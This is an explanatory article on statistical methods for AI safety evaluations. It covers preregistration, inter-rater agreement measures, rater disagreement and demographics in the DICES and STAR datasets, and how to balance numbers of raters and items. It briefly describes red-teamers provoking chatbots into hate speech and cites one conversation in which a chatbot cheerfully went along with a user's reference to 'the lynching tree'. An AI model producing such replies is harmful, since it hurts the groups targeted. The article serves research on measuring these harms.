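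Red-teamers also have to decide what counts as one attempt. Suppose 50 people each hold ten conversations with a model, and 60 of the 500 conversations produce harmful output. The attack success rate is 12% per conversation, but if 15 people were responsible for all 60, it is 30% per person. The rate can also change depending on how red-teamers define harmful output and whether they count conversations that people abandoned.

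Gelman argues in the blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that decisions about preparing data cause the same problems as decisions about analysing them. In a labelling study, researchers make most of these choices before they run a statistical test.

### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan and store a dated copy, usually in a public registry, before they see the data. They can still run other analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which ones the researchers planned.

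A registered report adds peer review at the planning stage. Researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal, and reviewers can suggest changes before the study is run. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. This protects against publication bias as well as flexible analysis.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

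A rate of 96% is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. But bias may not account for the whole gap of 52 percentage points between standard papers and registered reports, because researchers may choose registered reports for risky ideas or for replications of findings they doubt. Comparisons of ordinary preregistered studies with unregistered ones have given less consistent results.

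One possible reason is that researchers often depart from their plans. In a 2021 paper, Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found that only two had followed their plans completely. One study disclosed all its departures, and nine disclosed none. A reader who saw the journal's preregistration badge and did not look up the plan could easily have been misled.

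In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings had succeeded, and they credited reforms such as preregistration and large samples. Devezer and Joseph Bak-Coleman raised concerns about the paper, and the journal retracted it in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the paper's main claim, although the paper said they were preregistered. The journal was also concerned that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The team accepted that its statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the other concerns. The retraction removes a piece of evidence that the reforms work, but it doesn't show that they fail.

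Even if researchers follow a preregistered plan perfectly, other reasonable analyses of the same data could give different results, and registering one method in advance does not make it better than the alternatives. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the bias towards positive results but to have little effect on how much different analyses disagree. They recommend giving the data to several analysts, or having one team run every reasonable combination of analysis choices (a multiverse analysis). Gelman's preferred solution isn't a single preregistered comparison either.

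Preregistration and multiverse analysis work well together. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they like, and a multiverse analysis shows how much the result depends on which analysis is used.

### Preregistration in AI research

Few AI safety studies have used these methods as thoroughly as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). It tests whether AI models remain safe inside a scaffold, which is software that manages how a model works on a task, for example by splitting the task into parts. The study involved no human raters, but researchers who use people face the same kinds of choices about scoring. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses, the statistical tests and a margin of two percentage points within which an effect would count as negligible, then analysed 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Two scaffolds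 lowered the overall safety score by less than one point, within the margin. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Gringras's plan called for a language model to judge whether replies on one benchmark were refusals. An earlier version of the paper departed from the plan by searching for keywords, which could mistake long-winded reasoning for partial compliance. Four of five exploratory findings would have been wrong or overstated with keyword scoring. For example, a measure of whether DeepSeek's safety boundaries had softened fell 14.2 points with keywords but rose 3.6 with the judge. A supposed information leak fell from 39.3% with keywords to 4.4% with the judge.

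This does not prove that the model judge was right, and a check by human raters would have been stronger evidence. But the two methods agreed poorly, and someone who read only the keyword version would have had no reason to suspect that the results depended on the scoring. Because the registered plan specified the judge, readers could at least see the departure from the plan.

Gringras published a log of nine differences between the plan and the study, some of which have since been corrected. They include an extra model, a different statistical method and an incorrect limit on the length of replies. Gringras also found that questions registered as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were actually about facts. Gringras registered an addendum with new questions and kept the old ones as a comparison. The study excluded 2,000 responses that came from the wrong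 version of Google's Gemini.

The main result held in all 18 alternative analyses, but much of the apparent loss of safety may have been a problem with the test. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing parts of the task on. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of the points they had lost. Neither preregistration nor the alternative analyses could have revealed this problem, because all the analyses used the same responses. Gringras found it by examining what the models had received.

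Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a standard preregistration template for studies that replace human participants with AI models. Running another version of such an experiment costs pennies, so researchers can try many prompts and models and report only the combination that worked. Under the template, researchers specify exact model versions, the full text of prompts, rules for refusals and retries, and the instructions for any AI judge. They also report how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment, because a registered prediction means less if it was made after fourteen other prompts failed.

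As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from effects stronger than those typical in people to effects in the opposite direction. The range partly reflects real differences among the nine models and five questions used. Still, a researcher who reported only three models, chosen for their results, could make the effect look far more general than it is.

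Preference labelling with human raters falls in between. The ratings cost money, which limits how often a team can repeat the study. But generating replies and reanalysing the ratings both cost little, so the team still has plenty of flexibility before and after it collects the ratings.

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation but gives no count. Other evidence suggests that reporting is generally poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% of the distinct results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a setting used to generate the answers. Without these details, readers could not check a result against a preregistered plan even if one existed. The paper's reporting framework includes preregistration, but its database leaves research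 plans to separate registries.

In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025), Jason Collins reports finding "negligible pre-registration" in hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI. Fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When Collins emailed authors for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied. Collins was looking for ideas to use in financial services and did not draw a random sample, so these numbers are not reliable estimates for the whole field. They are consistent with the conference policies that Collins quotes, which encourage data sharing but do not require it.

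Collins expects practitioners to discover which findings are useless by trying them. That may work for a tool meant to improve financial decisions, because a company can measure the results. It is less likely to work in safety research, where a tool that fails to help people spot a rare, dangerous error could stay in use for years before anyone noticed.

### Exploration and fast-changing models

Some researchers object to preregistration because the purpose of their work is to explore. This is a good reason not to preregister an open-ended red-teaming exercise. If someone finds a prompt that reliably makes a model give dangerous instructions, the weakness exists whether or not anyone predicted it, and others can confirm it by trying the prompt.

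The argument is much weaker when the same team reports that a fix reduced the attack success rate from 12% to 7%, because the size of that reduction depends on how the team counts attempts and judges success. The team can explore first, then register its rules for counting and judging and test the fix with new attacks. If collecting more data is too expensive, it can set aside half of the conversations at the start, look for patterns in the rest, and test them on the half it set aside. Vaccaro points out that an unexpected finding becomes more credible when researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a preregistered study.

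Vaccaro also responds to an argument by John Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. But repeating the published version does not show how many other versions the researchers tried, and cheap experiments make it easier to try many. The argument does not apply to a costly laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

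Rapid change in the models is a bigger problem for registered reports than for preregistration. A journal might take months to review a plan, and the model could be out of date by then, whereas a preregistration can take an afternoon. Researchers can also preregister rules for model updates that they expect but cannot date. For example, they might switch to a new model only between stages of the study, or analyse participants separately if they used different versions. Vaccaro's template allows such staged plans if researchers write the rules beforehand.

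Researchers can still cheat by registering a plan after they have seen the results. Sharing the raw data, including the date of each rating, makes this riskier. Companies may worry that registering a plan would reveal an unreleased product, but they can keep a dated plan private until they publish the results.

### A model preregistration for a preference-labelling comparison

A plan for comparing two models on everyday health questions could be as short as this:

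- Question: Do raters prefer model B's replies to model A's? A preference of 55% to 45% is the smallest that would matter to the developer.
- Models: The team will record the exact version of each model, the system prompt and all settings. It will generate every reply on one day, before any rating begins. If a provider changes a model during that day, the team will discard all the replies and start again.
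- Items: The team will draw 800 questions at random from a fixed list and collect one reply per model. It will keep refusals and incomplete replies, and will not ask for replacements.
- Raters: A different crowdworker will judge each pair, with the replies in random order and the models' names hidden. The team will exclude anyone who fails both of two attention checks and recruit a replacement. It will not exclude people for speed or for unusual opinions.
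- Scoring: A preference for B counts as 1, a preference for A as 0, and a tie or "unsure" as 0.5. "Slightly better" and "much better" count the same.
- Stopping: The team will stop when all 800 pairs have a valid rating, and will not look at the preferences before then. This sample gives about 80% power to detect a 55% preference.
- Main analysis: The team will report the average score with a 95% confidence interval, and will conclude that raters prefer one model if the interval excludes 50%. It will call the difference too small to matter if the 90% interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. Both conclusions can be true at once. If neither is, the result is inconclusive.
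- Alternative analyses: The team will repeat the analysis without ties and "unsure" answers, with only the "much better" ratings, and with the excluded raters put back. It will publish all three results beside the main one.
- Pilot work: The team tried two versions of the instructions on 40 other pairs and chose the one that raters found clearer. It will not include those ratings in the results.
- Exploration and changes: The team will label any other analysis, such as a comparison by topic or length of reply, as exploratory. It will list every departure from this plan with its date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen the ratings by then.

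## Measuring and explaining disagreement among raters

The plan above gives each pair of replies to a single rater, which is enough to estimate which model people prefer overall, but not to show whether a second rater would have made the same choice. This matters a great deal for safety labels, because if one person marks a reply as unsafe and another marks it as safe, the developer has to decide what to do with it.

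### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies, with these results:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: safe | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 replies. But each of them calls 80% of the replies safe, so they would often agree even if they clicked at random in those proportions. Both would choose "unsafe" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and "safe" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement coefficient, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

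kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and on a numerical scale it can count large gaps as worse than small ones. In the example, the raters disagree on 20% of replies. Two ratings drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 32% of the time, so alpha is 0.38.

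The two coefficients differ in how they handle a strict rater. Suppose rater A flags 30 replies, and rater B flags only 10 of those 30. They still agree on 80 replies and alpha is still 0.38, but kappa rises to 0.41. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of flagging, so it allows for A's strictness, while alpha treats the raters as interchangeable and does not.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out how the ICC divides the variation in scores into differences between items, differences between raters, and a remainder. If these variances are 4, 1 and 3, the ICC for absolute agreement is 4/8, or 0.50. A second version, for consistency, ignores the differences between raters and gives 4/7, or 0.57.

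The right measure of agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that raters can rank faces in the same order while one of them gives higher scores throughout. This difference doesn't matter if a developer only wants to pick the better of two replies, but it does if the developer blocks every reply with a harm score above 5, because a stricter rater's scores would lead to more blocked replies.

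### Why rare harms lower kappa

Kappa tends to fall when one label is rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), passing 52 and rejecting one, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between passes and rejections, kappa rose to 0.77.

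Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low when nearly everything gets the same label, even if the raters are just as skilled. Chance agreement is already high, so a few disagreements remove most of the agreement that could exceed it. Suppose each rater catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the replies are harmful, the raters agree 79% of the time and kappa is 0.58. If only 2% are harmful, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is 0.18.

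A red-teaming study full of harmful replies will therefore tend to produce a higher kappa than a sample of ordinary conversations, so we learn little about the raters by comparing the two. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that other coefficients built like kappa have the same problem.

The low kappa still reflects a real problem. In the example with 2% harmful replies, about three-quarters of each rater's flags are false alarms, which the 90% agreement doesn't show. Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement separately for each label. The vets' agreement was 94% for dogs that could breed and 22% for dogs that could not. For the 100 replies in the first example, agreement is 88% for "safe" and 50% for "unsafe", and a safety team would probably learn more from the 50% than from kappa.

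### Why averages are more reliable than raters

Many datasets contain several ratings per item, and researchers use only the average. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers should then report the reliability of the average too. In their example, 13 people scored the similarity of 353 word pairs. The ICC was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of all 13.

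If raters are interchangeable, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of K ratings from the ICC of one:

ICC of the average = K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

If one rating has an ICC of 0.375, the average of five ratings has an ICC of 0.75, and the average of twenty has 0.92. Wong and Paritosh also replicated the word study twice with new people. Single ratings from the two replications agreed with an alpha of 0.57, and averages of 13 ratings with an alpha of 0.94.

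Averaging ratings from more people makes the average more predictable, because another group from the same pool would produce nearly the same one, but it doesn't make individuals agree more. If 40% of the pool sincerely objects to a reply, roughly 40% of any large group will object, and this consistency counts as excellent reliability. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend publishing two reliability figures, one for the labelling process and one for the averages that people use.

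### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose a chatbot writes a short story in which a character insults immigrants, and two raters disagree about whether the story is unsafe.

Raters may disagree because one of them made a slip, such as skimming the story or clicking the wrong button. Adding raters can correct for this, provided the slips don't all go in the same direction. If tiredness makes everyone more likely to click "safe", adding more tired raters will make the wrong answer look more certain.

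Raters may disagree because the item is ambiguous. For example, a story may break off before anyone can tell whether the narrator approves of an insult. With more raters, researchers can see that the item is hard to judge, but they need more context to resolve the ambiguity.

Raters may also read the instructions differently. If a rule forbids "promoting" hatred, one rater may think any hateful line in a story breaks it, while another may think only an endorsement does. Adding raters will show which reading is more popular. Rewriting the rule is cheaper and lets the developer specify which reading it meant.

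Finally, the raters may understand both the story and the rule but hold different values, with one caring more about artistic freedom and the other about the insult. Adding more raters can't settle that disagreement and can only show how common each view is among the kind of people who took part.

Agreement coefficients count all four sources of disagreement as error. To tell these sources apart, researchers can ask raters for their reasons or have them judge the same item again later. Disagreements caused by slips should often disappear the second time, while those caused by values should mostly persist, although raters also contradict themselves for other reasons.

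### How majority labels hide close votes

Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item to show how divided people are. The DICES dataset, which Google researchers built to study disagreement, is an exception. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the smaller set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

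These labels combine answers to 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" marks the whole conversation as unsafe, so a rater who ticked "yes" by mistake on 1% of the questions would mislabel about 15% of the conversations they considered safe. The task was also long, taking nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation.

According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a report on a lecture by project leader Lora Aroyo, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were very similar in about 20% of the 350 conversations. With only 20 to 50 raters, between 23% and 35% of conversations were ambiguous, and with fewer than 20 raters, around 40% or more were. Part of that increase is probably sampling noise, since a small group can split evenly by chance over a conversation that most people would judge the same way.

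Close votes were also common in an earlier study from the same project. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations from raters in India and the United States. In about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes.

Three to five ratings per item, which is more typical, would be too few to reveal many of these splits. If a population is evenly divided, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. If 60% of people consider a reply unsafe, a majority of five raters will call it safe about 32% of the time, and the resulting label will look the same as one that everybody agreed on.

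A safety expert at the company also labelled each of the 350 DICES conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Adding more crowd raters would not close such a one-sided gap. The gap suggests that the two groups applied different standards, or that the experts noticed dangers that the crowd missed.

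### What raters' backgrounds predict

Psychologists have long worried that their results depend on whom they study. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are often unusual, even in how strongly they experience a common visual illusion. But a narrow sample does not distort every finding. In the 2018 Many Labs 2 project, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 findings with 125 samples of people from 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and most findings varied little from one sample to another.

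Results from safety ratings are similarly mixed. In the study of 990 conversations, American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did, and women agreed with one another more than men did. In their abstract, Aroyo and colleagues also report significant differences between recruitment platforms, but in the results section they describe those differences as not significant.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 252 raters from both DICES sets. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Sixty-one raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

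That gap is plausible given the history of lynching, but it is probably larger than most because the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration. Even if Black and White raters had identical views, comparing their ratings of 350 conversations could produce as many as 17 significant differences by chance.

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women's odds of choosing "unsafe" were a little under half those of White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose it. Age had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. It reports in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in the discussion that younger raters chose "unsafe" more often.

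Even a real difference between groups may be of little use for predicting how any one person will rate. If two groups' average strictness differs by 0.3 standard deviations, a random member of the stricter group is stricter than a random member of the other only 58% of the time. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added raters' demographics to models that predict who will find a text toxic, and the predictions did not significantly improve.

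*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, using 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including the smaller DICES set. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text and either the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. The ID number improved predictions far more than the demographics did for raters whose earlier judgements the model had been trained on. For new raters, the demographics added almost nothing.

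Demographics seemed to help with familiar raters, but mostly with those who had a unique combination of traits. When only one person has a given profile, a model can use it to identify that person without learning anything about the group. This suggests that much of the lasting variation in how raters judge in these datasets is individual rather than demographic.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found the opposite. Adding demographics improved their predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding survey answers raised the improvement to 22%. The name-tag explanation does not fit these results well, because adding rater IDs to the demographics made the predictions worse. The two teams used different data and kinds of model, so it is hard to know which result is more typical. Both results suggest that a developer who wants to predict people's judgments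 should ask them about more than their age and race.

### Matching raters to the group at risk

A developer may still want to hear from particular people because a harmful reply would affect them. *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations, each aimed at making it break a specific rule. Some attackers had to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Two members of that group then judged on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained why.

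If their scores were at least two points apart, an arbitrator from the same group read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third score and explained it. The researchers kept all three scores. In total, 286 people worked as raters or arbitrators. Doctors and other medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

To test whether matching mattered, the researchers gave some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes to people outside the targeted group.

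| Rule | Raters in the group | Raters outside it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% judged it broken | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's main text gives the last figure for outside raters as 30%, but 39% is closer to the separate results for the two rules.

The gap for hate speech is large enough to affect which replies a developer tries to fix. But the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. A simple comparison of percentages treats every rating as independent, although the same people rated many conversations. Both kinds of rater judged only 17% of these conversations, so much of the comparison is between different conversations. The result also may not extend to other rules, since there was no clear gap for stereotypes.

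The written explanations are arguably the most useful part of the design. Alpha was 0.50 on the four-point scale, but that figure alone is not enough to work out what to change. The researchers learned from the explanations that raters disagreed over whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype, whether a disclaimer excuses one, and whether to blame a chatbot that an attacker has tricked. Many of these disagreements are about the instructions, and a clearer rule would settle them. Raters from the targeted group were also more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which looks more like a difference in experience or values.

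Arbitration gives the developer a decision without making the raters agree. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both sides carefully, but careful people can still reach different decisions. Sending some disputed conversations to two arbitrators independently would show how much the outcome depends on the arbitrator.

### Whether to combine the labels

Researchers disagree about whether to combine ratings into one label or keep the whole distribution. The practical argument for combining them is that developers must make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to add a reply to the training data or release a model. Averaging also removes many accidental rating errors. Weidinger and colleagues accept that there is a case for preserving disagreement on subjective tasks, but argue that red-teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations.

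Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) reuse DICES for the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They object that combining ratings into one label treats real disagreement as noise. A majority vote can also ignore the same raters every time. If 40% of raters always object to a certain kind of joke, every such joke is labeled "acceptable", and a model trained on those labels learns nothing about the objection. Averaging the ratings would at least record that 40% objected.

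A distribution of ratings can mislead too. If everyone considers a reply safe but 10% of raters click at random, about 5% of the votes will be "unsafe", and a reader could mistake carelessness for a minority view. The distribution also may not represent the public. The smaller DICES set aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age and racial group, so its percentages do not estimate what Americans as a whole think.

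Removing careless raters risks losing sincere minority opinions. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed unusually often with everyone else, but checked each suspicious case by hand before excluding anyone.

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by storing every rating with an anonymous rater ID and combining the ratings only when they need a decision. They can then choose a rule that suits the purpose. A developer might remove a reply about explosives if 20% of raters consider it dangerous, but require a majority before removing a rude joke. Other researchers can apply different rules to the same ratings and see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers still have to decide whose judgement should count, and by how much, because they can't determine that from an agreement coefficient.

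Demographic findings often influence that choice, but many are fragile. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education had 3.12 times the odds of White raters of calling a conversation unsafe. The 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with slightly lower odds or with odds nearly sixteen times as high. The whole dataset had only ten Indigenous raters, and even fewer can have had that level of education.

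Collecting more than 100,000 ratings does not solve this problem, because the strength of the evidence about a group depends mainly on how many of its members took part. The racial groups in the smaller DICES set had between 13 and 25 raters each. By the formula given earlier, a comparison between two groups of 22 raters has 80% power only if their average strictness differs by at least about 0.84 standard deviations.

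The researchers also crossed eight racial categories with gender, age, education and stage of data collection, which produces dozens of comparisons. Multilevel models can reduce false alarms by pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, but Homan and colleagues applied this adjustment to individual raters and conversations, not to demographic groups. They describe one of their hypotheses, that raters of colour are more sensitive to unsafe content, as exploratory, and the other subgroup results deserve similar caution.

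The differences may still be real, and ignoring them would also be a mistake if a chatbot's replies hurt some groups more than others. The conversations are public, so the findings are fairly easy to test. Researchers could preregister the three or four differences they most expect to see again, recruit a hundred or more new raters from each group concerned, and have them judge the same conversations.

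## How many raters and how many items

Recruiting new raters for the DICES conversations would show whether the differences between groups hold for new people, but not whether they hold for new conversations. The 350 conversations are also a sample, and the same raters might have split differently on another 350.

### People and materials are both samples

Psychologists who study language have known about this problem since the 1960s. Suppose an experimenter times 40 people as they recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they recognise the nouns faster. An ordinary statistical test indicates whether the result would probably hold for another 40 people given the same words. But the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, and these 20 nouns may happen to be shorter or more familiar than most.

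In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Statisticians call a factor random if a study includes only a sample of the people or materials its conclusion is about, and fixed if it includes all of them. Clark objected that researchers treated their words as fixed while drawing conclusions about language in general. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, published three years later, used simulations to show that tests that allowed for the sampling of people or materials, but not both, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more.

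Researchers can sometimes treat their materials as fixed. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that the problem does not arise in some situations, and that the right approach is debatable in others. For example, if a company wants to know how people react to the one crisis message its chatbot always sends, that message is the only item that matters. But the choice of messages adds uncertainty when the company tests ten of them to learn how people react to the chatbot in general.

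Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that the same mistake was common well beyond the study of language, such as in experiments where people respond to photographs of faces. One of their examples was Bem's work on extrasensory perception. They later wrote in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017) that many failures to replicate probably stem from this mistake. They also argued in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) that a replication should use new materials as well as new people.

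AI safety studies face the same risk when, as in the earlier example, fifty raters all judge the same ten conversations. Counting all 500 ratings as independent makes the problem worse, because it ignores the limited number of both raters and conversations.

### The uncertainty in an average score

Suppose K raters each score the same N replies for harm on a five-point scale, and researchers want the average. Each score is the sum of four parts:

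score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how much more harmful than average a reply seems to people in general, and the rater effect is how strict a rater is across all replies. The residual is everything else, including slips and one person's particular reaction to one reply. If the researchers repeated the study with new raters and new replies, the variance of their average would be:

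V = item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (NK)

The standard error is the square root of V. Adding items reduces the first term but not the error that comes from how strict the raters are. The error from an unrepresentative set of items stays the same however many raters are added.

If the three variances are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.35, a single score has a variance of 0.50. A researcher who treats 1,000 ratings as independent would divide 0.50 by 1,000 and get a standard error of 0.022. The true figure is much larger:

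| Items (N) | Raters (K) | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.104 | 46 |
| 45 | 22 | 0.069 | 104 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.080 | 79 |

With 200 items and five raters, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of almost five. If the true average were 3, a researcher using the naive standard error would wrongly reject 3 as the average about 67% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. More items would barely help, because with five raters the correct standard error cannot fall below √(0.05/5), or 0.10.

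The best split has about 22 raters. The residual term is the same for every split, since NK is always 1,000, so only the other two terms matter. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when:

K = √(total ratings × rater variance / item variance)

Here that is √(1,000 × 0.05 / 0.10), or 22.4.

All of this assumes that every rater judges every item. If raters split the items equally, the rater variance is divided by the total number of raters, however many ratings each item gets. Suppose the 50 raters in the last row of the table each judge 20 different replies, instead of judging the same 20. The workload is the same, but the study now covers 1,000 replies and the standard error falls from 0.080 to 0.038. If 1,000 people each judge one reply, the naive figure of 0.022 is correct. The model preregistration for comparing two chatbots on health questions used this design, with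 a different crowdworker for each of its 800 pairs.

An accurate average therefore requires many raters in total, but not many ratings of each item.

### Comparing two models

When researchers compare two models, the variances that matter are those of the differences between the models' scores. If a rater scores both models' replies to the same question, the rater's general strictness affects both scores equally and cancels out. Judd and colleagues explain that the remaining variation between raters comes from how they view one model relative to the other. For example, one rater may favour the model with longer replies, while another favours the model with shorter ones.

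Suppose the rater variance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 for this reason. The item variance doubles to 0.20 if the two models' replies to the same question vary independently, and the residual variance doubles to 0.70. A thousand ratings now provide 500 differences, so the best number of raters, K, is √(500 × 0.01 / 0.20), or 5. With five raters and 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.073. If the researchers had kept 22 raters and used about 23 questions, it would have been 0.103.

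The best design for measuring how harmful a model is can be a poor one for finding out which of two models is more harmful. Raters' general strictness affects side-by-side preference labels much less than separate ratings, because each label is already a comparison.

### Simulating the choice between raters and items

The formula applies to averages, but researchers often score models in other ways. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to find the best split between raters and items for several measures. The simulations tested how well models' labels for text, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", matched those of human raters.

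They started with five sets of real human ratings, including DICES, and estimated how opinions tend to divide in each. The simulator then generated new items. For one conversation, it might set the probability of a person saying "safe" at 60%, "unsafe" at 30% and "unsure" at 10%. It drew K human labels from those probabilities and K labels for model A from the same probabilities, which made model A as good as a model could be. For model B, it first mixed the probabilities with random noise, which made up 30% of the mixture in the main results.

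A was better by design, so a good study should detect this. To get a p-value, Pandita and colleagues also simulated pairs of models with no difference between them and calculated how often those pairs produced a gap as large as the one between A and B. They repeated the process 1,000 times for each combination of N and K, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 ratings per item.

The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, with the best K in brackets. Accuracy is how often the model's most common label matches the raters'. Total variation is the gap between the model's label percentages and the raters', so it also reflects minority opinions.

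| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of conversations) | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings, and the smallest budget nearly always had more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in a Google blog post, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

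That advice applies mainly to measures like total variation. If 70% of people would call a comment safe, a single rating makes opinion look unanimous. Two single ratings of the same comment would differ 42% of the time, so even a perfect model would seem to match people badly. With 100 ratings in each set being compared, both sets would be close to 70% safe, and a real difference between models would be easier to see.

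Accuracy usually worked best with one or two ratings per item. More ratings per item make a noisy model's most common label more likely to be right, so model B catches up with model A. They also mean fewer items when the total number of ratings is fixed. With 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations at one rating per item, but in only 41% at 100. Many of the other simulations at 100 were presumably ties, since they had only 25 items.

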